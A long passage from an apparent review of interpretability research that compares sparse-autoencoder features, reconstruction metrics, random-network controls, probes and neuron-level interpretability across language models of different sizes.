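Both studies also mainly describe well-matched features. Lan and colleagues removed feature pairs that responded mostly to punctuation or blank space and pairs with no strongly activating token in common, which raised the scores considerably. A high score therefore means that the shared features are arranged similarly in both models. It doesn't show how many of the larger model's features have no counterpart in the smaller one, including features for concepts that only the larger model represents.

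### Features shared between languages

Larger models might also represent the same concepts more abstractly. A good test is whether a feature responds to a concept in any language or only in one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the bridge in several languages, but a single feature can't show how this changes with size.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, with a smaller model. The study used features from a related kind of dictionary, trained to reproduce the output of the MLPs. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature active anywhere in each version. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of features active in both divided by the number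 active in at least one. If 100 features are active on the English version and 120 on the French, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60/160, or 37.5%.

Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Compared with this baseline, features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than the smaller model did, and the increase was especially large when Chinese was paired with either of the two languages that use the Latin alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

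English and French share many words and word fragments, so a feature that responds to spelling could be active in both. But spelling can hardly explain an overlap between English and Chinese.

Haiku also uses some of these shared features. The researchers gave it a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. The intervention required about six times the normal strength. The features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, so the shared features were not entirely neutral between languages.

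In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee noted that longer text samples had more features in common. One possible reason was that weak, meaningless activations accumulate as a text gets longer. To check, they compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, then only the last. In translated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results suggest that the model builds up a richer representation of the meaning as it reads. They described the work as preliminary.

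The comparison between Haiku and the smaller model is less controlled than those within the Pythia family. Anthropic did not name the smaller model in either account, so outsiders can't tell whether the two were trained on similar text. A model trained on less French and Chinese might share fewer features between languages, whatever its size. Dictionary size matters too, because a larger dictionary could split a multilingual feature into separate features for each language and so reduce the overlap.

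Depth may partly explain the difference. If features near a model's input and output are specific to one language, a deeper model has more layers in between where shared features can form. The one-layer transformer has no middle layers, which may be one reason its dictionary has separate features for Arabic and Hebrew script.

### Points of agreement

The clearest finding across study designs is that small and large models have much in common. Representing parts of speech takes about as many neurons in small Pythia models as in large ones, structural features transfer fairly reliably between two sizes of GPT-2, and matched features have related arrangements in two sizes of Gemma. The jump that Sawmya and colleagues found is consistent with this if it measures alignment. On that reading, Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters represent exam questions so similarly that a rotation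 is enough to make most of the largest model's features fire.

The studies also suggest, though less firmly, that models of different sizes differ mainly in specific concepts. As models grow, they develop neurons dedicated to facts about people, and semantic features transfer worst between models. The quantization model would predict both results, but neither shows that the smaller model lacks the concepts, because dedicated neurons show how a model stores a fact, and the maps between models are least accurate for anything rare. Huang and colleagues looked for particular features in models of many sizes, and their experiments remain better evidence that small models fail to learn some of them.

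Among these studies, only Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an unnamed smaller model suggests that larger models have more abstract features. Only Sawmya and colleagues found a sudden change at a particular size. In Gurnee and colleagues' study of Pythia models, different concepts gained dedicated neurons at different model sizes, and many concepts showed no clear trend.

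## What the scores measure: reconstruction, cost and random-network controls

Comparing the features of a small model with those of a large one is fair only if both dictionaries describe their models about equally well. If the larger model's dictionary leaves out more, a concept that the model represents may be missing from the dictionary. Researchers use several scores to measure how much of its model a dictionary reproduces, but most of these scores shift with scale for reasons unrelated to concepts.

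### How much of the one-layer model the features explain

Bricken and colleagues said this was the question they were least able to answer. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 features, recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Weakening the sparsity penalty can also raise this percentage.

The team expected each further percentage point to take more features than the last. The figures fit this, since 32 times as many features closed only about three quarters of the remaining gap. A feature also counts towards the score whether or not anyone can interpret it, and many features in the widest dictionaries had no obvious meaning. The share that people understand must therefore be lower than the 94.5% that the dictionary reproduces.

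A stricter test would replace each feature's activations with those a language model predicts from the feature's written description. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 per 4,096-token passage at 2023 prices.

### Two scores for the same GPT-4 dictionary

Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million features and reconstructs the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Replacing the original activations with this reconstruction recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

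Both figures can be true because one compares the increase in loss with the effect of zeroing the stream, and the other compares it with the effect of reducing training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 has a loss of 2.0 and that zeroing the stream raises it to 11.0, about the loss from guessing at random among 60,000 tokens. Recovering 98.2% of the 9.0 gap leaves a loss of 2.16. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 7.5%, a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute also has a loss of 2.16.

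The first score misleads because its baseline is a model that no longer works. Most of the improvement from random guessing to GPT-4 comes from predicting things that far weaker models also predict, such as which words are common and which can follow "of the". The difference between GPT-4 and a model with a tenth of its compute fits into the last 2%. Because of the choice of baseline, the 98.2% also can't be compared with the one-layer model's 79%. If zeroing raised the loss by only 0.5, the same damage of 0.16 would give a score of 68%.

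Measurements on Pythia models show the same effect with real losses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of ten language models. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 64 active per token. The table gives their results on Wikipedia text for the four Pythia models. The last column leaves out the direction along which activations vary most.

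| Model | Features | Loss alone | Loss with dictionary | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 4.54 | 4.72 | 2.0% | 11% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 3.95 | 4.11 | 1.0% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 3.19 | 3.30 | 0.9% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 1.3% | 28% |

With its dictionary inserted, Pythia-6.9B predicts slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B does without one. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so training the smaller one took about a fifth of the compute. But if zeroing the stream raised every model's loss to 11, all four dictionaries would recover between 97% and 99% of the loss, and the difference would be easy to miss.

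### When one direction holds most of the variance

Explained variance has a different flaw, shown in the last two columns of the table. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. Early MLP layers write these massive activations, and attention heads in later layers attend to the tokens that carry them. Because variance depends on squared distances, these few values can cause up to 99.9% of it to lie along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

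If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary makes almost no error along it, then

unexplained share elsewhere ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989, so the error outside the main direction is about 890 times the reported error. The dictionary explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside that direction. The spatial reasoning study mentioned earlier, which had an explained variance above 0.99, used the same language model, and massive activations may account for part of its score.

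The dictionary for Pythia-6.9B scores better than the one for Pythia-70M on total variance, but it leaves two and a half times as much variance unexplained outside the main direction.

Scaling every activation vector to the same length first, as OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 do, can remove most of the problem. With the same dictionary, the error outside the main direction is 1.03 times the total error on scaled vectors and 10.9 times on unscaled ones. Gao and colleagues scaled GPT-4's activations in the same way, so their error figures are probably much less distorted. The explained variances reported for Claude 3 Sonnet (65%) and Qwen (99%) can't be ranked without knowing how each team treated the activations.

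Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Dictionaries trained with TopK can rebuild the main direction from many different sets of features, and removing one feature from a set upsets the balance among the rest. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training, most of the top features did have a match. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, the kind used for the one-layer model and Claude, showed little of this problem.

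### The price of a larger dictionary

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error depends on dictionary size n and the number k of active features per token. For GPT-4, they fitted the formula

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the share of the variance left unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k, so it acts as a floor. With k = 32, the formula becomes

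L ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

The table evaluates it at the size of the main one-layer dictionary and at the size of the largest GPT-4 dictionary.

| Active features per token | Error with 4,096 features | Error with 16.8 million features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.585 | 0.299 | 0.199 |
| 128 | 0.518 | 0.231 | 0.177 |

With 32 active features, making the dictionary 4,096 times larger only halves the error, and two thirds of the remaining error is the floor, which a larger dictionary cannot reduce. Allowing 128 active features lowers the floor and makes each doubling of the dictionary more effective. The formula holds only while k, the number of active features, is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

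Larger dictionaries also need more text. The number of tokens before the error stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of features. Doubling a GPT-4 dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times the text and, since compute is roughly proportional to features times tokens, about 3.1 times the compute. At these rates, going from 4,096 features to 16.8 million would halve the error but take about 220 times the text and 900,000 times the compute.

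The number of training tokens needed per feature falls as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this trend must break eventually, because each feature would otherwise have almost no training examples. The trend may already understate the tokens needed for rare concepts, because the reconstruction error is an average dominated by common features and can level off before the rarest features have settled. The earlier estimate that compute grows with the square of the number of features was based on the assumption that each rare concept must appear a fixed number of times in training.

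Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the number of different activations while keeping the amount of training fixed. They trained each dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B on 1.28 billion activation vectors, drawn from stored samples of different sizes and repeated as often as necessary. A dictionary of 16,000 features needed about 20 to 40 million different vectors, and each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled that number, up to 160 to 320 million for 128,000 features. Adding new vectors beyond these amounts reduced the error very little.

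Repeating a sample doesn't add concepts that it lacks. If each token has an independent probability p of containing a concept, a sample of U tokens misses that concept with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, a sample of 20 million has a 14% chance of missing it. A sample that is large enough for good reconstruction can still be too small for rare concepts.

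The data requirement also weakens the Pythia comparison above. Delisle and Tan trained every dictionary on 5 million different activation vectors. If the requirement for Llama also holds for Pythia, that is about enough for the 2,048 features of the smallest dictionary but only an eighth to a quarter of what the largest needed. Part of the higher error for Pythia-6.9B could therefore come from too little data.

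Dead features waste training compute. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in the largest GPT-4 dictionary by initializing each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. That left about 15 million alive features, more than in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which is twice the size.

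### Larger language models need larger dictionaries

The language model is fixed in all of these figures. Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on models of several sizes that share GPT-4's design. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by a smaller proportion in larger models than in smaller ones.

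Koriagin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with open models. Dictionaries of 32,000 features with the same training budget explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B and 74.3% in Qwen3-8B, so the unexplained part was about a quarter larger in the larger model. But layer depth alone can produce gaps of a similar order. In Llama-3.1-8B, dictionaries of this size explained 71.3% at layer 5, 68.1% at layer 15 and 69.7% at layer 25.

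The obvious interpretation is that larger models represent more concepts, so a dictionary of a given size covers a smaller share of them. Larger models might instead have more concepts active on each token, and a fixed limit of k active features would leave some out. Their vectors also have more dimensions. In the Pythia experiments, 64 active features meant one for every 8 dimensions of the smallest model's residual stream but one for every 64 dimensions of the largest model's. Distinguishing these explanations would take a series of runs in which k grows with the language model.

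Whichever explanation is right, using dictionaries of equal size for a small and a large model biases the comparison. The large model's dictionary will usually be less complete, so it would miss some of the concepts that only the large model has.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Gao and colleagues did not expect the floor in their formula. They suggested that activations might contain another kind of structure, or in the extreme case unstructured noise, which no dictionary could describe with a few features.

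Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the reconstruction error of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each dictionary, they fitted a single linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation vector. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Random noise would not be predictable in this way, so the result suggests that the dictionaries systematically miss whole groups of directions, some of which a larger dictionary might learn.

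The part of the error that no linear map could predict, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. The team trained new dictionaries on each part of the error separately. Those trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable features. This part still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. A slower, more exact method of choosing the feature strengths barely reduced it, while using dictionary outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

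Large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones. A small dictionary's error on each token predicted much of the variation in a larger one's. Adding features therefore reduces the average error without removing the difficult cases.

One proposed source of the floor is curvature. Some concepts seem to lie along curves, such as a circle for the days of the week, and a dictionary has to approximate a curve with straight directions. In *The Geometric Wall* (2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could vary independently. As the dictionary grew, error fell more slowly on higher-dimensional surfaces, and more error remained at the largest dictionary size on more curved ones.

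They also fitted a scaling law at each of the 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 844 published dictionaries. The exponent varied across layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted it better than depth did. The exponent for GPT-4 comes from a single layer, so it may not describe the rest of the model. A difference in exponent between two language models could also come from the choice of layer.

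It is still unclear whether the floor is permanent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that approximating a curve more closely may just require more features, with no error that persists at every size. It also warns that a fitted constant describes an extrapolation and does not prove a limit for every method. Koriagin and colleagues' fit for Llama-3.1-8B implies that dictionaries with 32 active features could explain at most 76% of the variance, but the best one they trained reached only 72%. Nobody has yet trained a dictionary large enough to test that ceiling or the one for GPT-4.

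### Dictionaries for networks with random weights

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show whether the features come from what the model learned or from patterns in the text itself. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the one-layer transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the values in each matrix but destroys the arrangement that training produced.

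Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would.

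Heap and colleagues extended this control to five Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their 2025 paper, now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compares each trained model with four altered versions:

- All weights replaced with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals, matrix by matrix.
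- The same replacement, but keeping the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.
- The weights the model had before any training.
- The trained weights, but with a new random vector every time a token appears, so that no token has a consistent vector.

The last version was a control expected to fail. The dictionaries used the TopK design with 32 active features. They had 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Each was trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each dictionary, then used each feature's description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated that feature. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

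In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was often similar too. Loss recovered was uninformative, because a random network predicts text badly with or without a dictionary. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained model, and the gap narrowed in larger models.

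Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific as dictionaries grow, which makes them easier to recognize. The same rise appears in networks that learned nothing, so a higher automated score for a large model than for a small one is poor evidence that the large model learned clearer concepts.

Random networks can score well because their activations still carry information about the input token. Each token starts as a fixed vector, and random weights transform the same input in the same way, so a dictionary can learn a direction for that token. One feature in the untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on the word "papers", and a feature three quarters of the way through a randomized version fires on "tasks". A description that names the word predicts such a feature almost perfectly. The control breaks the link between a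 token and its vector, which explains why its scores collapse.

To separate these features from more complex ones, the team measured how a feature's activity is spread over tokens:

H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an H of 2.08. H increased with depth in the trained models, but it tended to be lower in the random versions and did not increase in the same way.

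Features that fire on unrelated tokens also have a high H, so a high H is not enough by itself. The control's features had consistently high H and low scores. In the random versions, features with higher H generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained Pythia-6.9B had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

The two studies' results differ largely because they evaluated features differently. Both found single-token features in random networks. Bricken and colleagues read the other features and found that they did not make sense. Heap and colleagues averaged a score that gives full credit for recognizing a single word, so single-token features could raise the average even if the others scored poorly. Bricken and colleagues' one-layer study also tested the features' effects on the output, which automated scores based only on where a feature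 fires do not measure. Claude's predictions of those effects were no better than chance for the shuffled network.

The one-layer model is also smaller than any of the Pythia models, and the gap between trained and random networks was widest for the smallest models. Its dictionary decomposes neuron activations, whereas the Pythia dictionaries decompose the residual stream. The original token vector remains part of the residual stream's sum at every layer, which probably makes single-token features easier to find there. Dictionary size seems less important, since increasing it from 12,288 to 98,304 features in Pythia-160M had little effect on the comparison.

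### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the control by keeping the trained language model and making part of the dictionary random. One version froze the feature directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder in the same way. A third let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

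The third version scored almost as well as ordinary dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did about as well on a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual scores aren't enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

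This restriction still leaves plenty of room for learning, however, because a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The strictly frozen versions did much worse on reconstruction, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Training improves these scores, but a dictionary whose directions are still largely random can come fairly close to the scores of a fully trained one.

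The same team tested dictionaries on artificial data, where the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features whose frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 300,000. Each dictionary had 3,200 features and the correct average number active per example. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

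In this data, rare features were as strong as common ones when present, and no language model had failed to learn them. Reconstruction training alone produced a dictionary of common features with a respectable score.

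## Whether large models still need dictionaries: probes, neurons and text explanations

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the concepts behind them, so some researchers judge dictionaries by their usefulness instead. If a dictionary separates a model's concepts, it should be more useful than a simpler method for a practical task, such as detecting a user's harmful intent.

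### Detecting concepts that already have a name

The standard simple method is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations x from texts that they have labelled for some concept, then fit a weight vector w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

gives the probability that the concept is present. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A dictionary probe uses the strengths of k selected features instead of x:

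p = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x) + b)

There is good reason to expect probes on a few dictionary features to do better than probes on the full activation vector x when labels are scarce. In Gemma-2-9B, x has 3,584 numbers. With a few dozen labelled texts, many choices of the weights w separate the examples perfectly, and most of them rely on chance patterns in the sample. A probe with 16 features has only 17 numbers to fit, which leaves less room for error if one of those features represents the concept.

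In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They chose four conditions that are hard for ordinary probes: few examples, one answer much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test texts of a different kind from the training texts.

Researchers tested whether having dictionary probes available improves results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once from ordinary methods alone and once with dictionary probes included, and compared the two picks on fresh data. This test is stricter than counting wins, because with enough methods and tasks, every method sometimes wins by luck. Dictionary probes beat the other methods on some tasks, but adding them brought no consistent improvement.

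The team had hoped for a different result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their informal account, describes how early results repeatedly favoured dictionaries, but the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. They also came to doubt that reconstruction loss is a good guide to usefulness.

In a narrower test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They tested the detector on jailbreaks that were not in its training examples, because it could have learned to recognize particular tricks instead of harmful intent.

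Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on the single best feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Choosing too few features can't explain all of this. The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction, and such a probe computes

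w · x̂ = w · b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

which is a weighted sum over every feature in the dictionary. These probes also did worse on new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost information about harmful intent that the language model represents in a simple, linear form.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but the studies used different tasks and reached the same conclusion. In response, DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by December 2025 the team had also shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, towards problems where it could measure practical progress.

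### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that detection is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what a researcher has already thought of, whereas a dictionary needs no labels. Templeton and colleagues made this argument when they compared feature steering with a simpler method. A good example is the one-layer study's feature for base64 strings that decode to readable text, which nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

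Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out other uses for dictionaries. But they also tried some tasks closer to discovery, such as finding poor-quality data and spurious correlations in a dataset (patterns that happen to go with the right answer but have nothing to do with it). Dictionaries looked promising on both, but simple methods without them achieved similar results.

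The reply therefore needs evidence that a dictionary reveals something surprising that a researcher would not have found as easily by searching the data, examining the neurons or asking another language model to look for it.

### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

Dictionary research began from the observation that interpreting single neurons can be misleading. In the one-layer study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had generalized too far from such results. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic neurons.

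He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model, that about nine in ten of the neurons' poles mainly do one thing, though many also have minor, closely related meanings. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

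A pole is one end of a neuron's range. The one-layer model's neurons use the ReLU, so their activations are never negative. Those in Qwen models multiply two readings of the residual stream:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 4, the gate is about 3.9, and the neuron's activation is about 7.9 when u · x is 2 and −7.9 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −4, the gate is about −0.07 and the neuron is almost off in both cases. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign may have its own meaning.

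Counting poles makes the neurons look more interpretable than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responds to sailing at one end and tax law at the other has two clean poles, even though the topics are unrelated. Counting the poles separately has some justification, because later layers can distinguish the two topics by the sign of the activation. But the neurons of the one-layer model had only one pole each, so they could not separate unrelated topics this way.

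The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Whether these neurons have one function or several depends on the cut-off and on how broad a single function can be. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons he has studied more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. He opposes a standard threshold for all neurons and warns against treating any single score as precise.

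Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single feature when they activate strongly, so Bricken and colleagues did not rely on strong activations. A neuron could therefore pass Cammarata's test but fail theirs.

| | One-layer study | Cammarata's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 512 | About 1.6 million |
| Unit | Neuron | Pole |
| Activations examined | Drawn evenly from the whole range | No standard threshold |
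| Procedure | One rater, who did not know which units were neurons | Preliminary audits |
| Result | Median score of 0 out of 14 | About 90% with one main job |

Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two results. A useful test would be to have a blind rater score neurons from Qwen3-32B with the 14-point rubric, and to audit the one-layer model's 512 neurons with Goodfire's tools.

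### Coarse concepts or unrelated mixtures

Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these triggers unrelated.

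Cammarata's most controlled evidence comes from image networks. InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, has almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, while keeping the network's size and training data the same. He now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has neurons for many specific kinds of car.

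If language models behave in the same way, a small model's concepts are coarse rather than jumbled. The theory of how training assigns situations to a neuron allows this. In the earlier example of one neuron and four equally common situations, the loss is lowest when the neuron fires for two of them, and it is the same for every pair. The loss therefore explains why a neuron serves several situations, but not which ones. Similar situations are presumably easier to detect with one set of weights, which would favour coarse concepts. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues suggested in their study of Pythia that a general neuron for capital letters in a small model could be replaced by several specialized ones in a larger model.

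The one-layer transformer is a difficult case for this view. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and it's hard to think of a coarse concept that covers all four. Image classification may also suit the hypothesis unusually well, because cars, dogs and birds form natural families, and a network that confuses two kinds of car still gets most of the answer right. In language modeling, by contrast, the next word after a Korean syllable has little in common with the next word after a citation.

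Cammarata also reinterprets one of the founding examples of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

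### Measurements on a newer Qwen model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, November 2026) reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert MLPs to zero on each run raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, since an explanation that ignores the weak ones leaves out relatively little of what the model does.

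However, a 2.9% rise in loss would undo about two fifths of the improvement between the two Pythia models described earlier. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had a loss only 7% lower than the 1.4-billion-parameter one, after about five times as much training compute. The remaining 7.8% of activations also leaves far more items to examine than a dictionary does. In Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries of a million or more features had fewer than 300 active per token.

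Next, the researchers asked how many separate roles a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes", instead of grouping the texts that activate the neuron by topic. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but neurons with several important modes had only a few.

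This definition can make a neuron look simpler or more complicated than a reader of its top examples would expect. Two topics count as one role if the model processes them through the same circuit. The study also uses random directions as a baseline, so a neuron deserves special status only if its explanation is simpler or more predictive than that of an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues report three tests:

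- Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When these replaced the real ones, they repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- Agents wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

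The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about Colorado. If the errors fall equally on both kinds of passage and a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, a judge reading ordinary text would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. The simulation is a harder test because it requires the right strength on each token and measures the effect on the model's own predictions. It resembles a test that Bricken and colleagues considered too expensive in 2023, which would replace a feature's real activations with predictions from written descriptions.

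### What superposition can still explain

Interpretable neurons would not eliminate superposition. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, and each neuron writes its output along one direction in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. Even if only one neuron in a hundred had its own meaning, the stream would have to carry about 16,000 distinct directions, more than three times as many as it has dimensions. Claude's dictionaries describe the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status. Cammarata's evidence is most relevant to dictionaries for MLPs, such as those in the one-layer study.

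Neurons can also each have one clear function while many concepts have no neuron of their own. For example, the three Pythia neurons identify "social security" only in combination. Cammarata's percentages describe only neurons, so they don't test superposition, the claim that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A fair test of whether neurons are enough would start from a list of concepts, as Templeton and colleagues did with London boroughs, and look for a neuron or small group of neurons for each.

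There is also contrary evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose neurons were harder to interpret than its features. Better tools might change that conclusion, because Templeton and colleagues judged neurons mainly by the text that activates them rather than by the circuits around them, and had no agents to run follow-up experiments.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response on the forum LessWrong, raises a different concern. Researchers first turned to interpretability to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, including in situations unlike the training data. The choice of prompts therefore matters, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text might do something else in an unusual situation. The same response praises the work, but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to models with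 undisclosed architectures.

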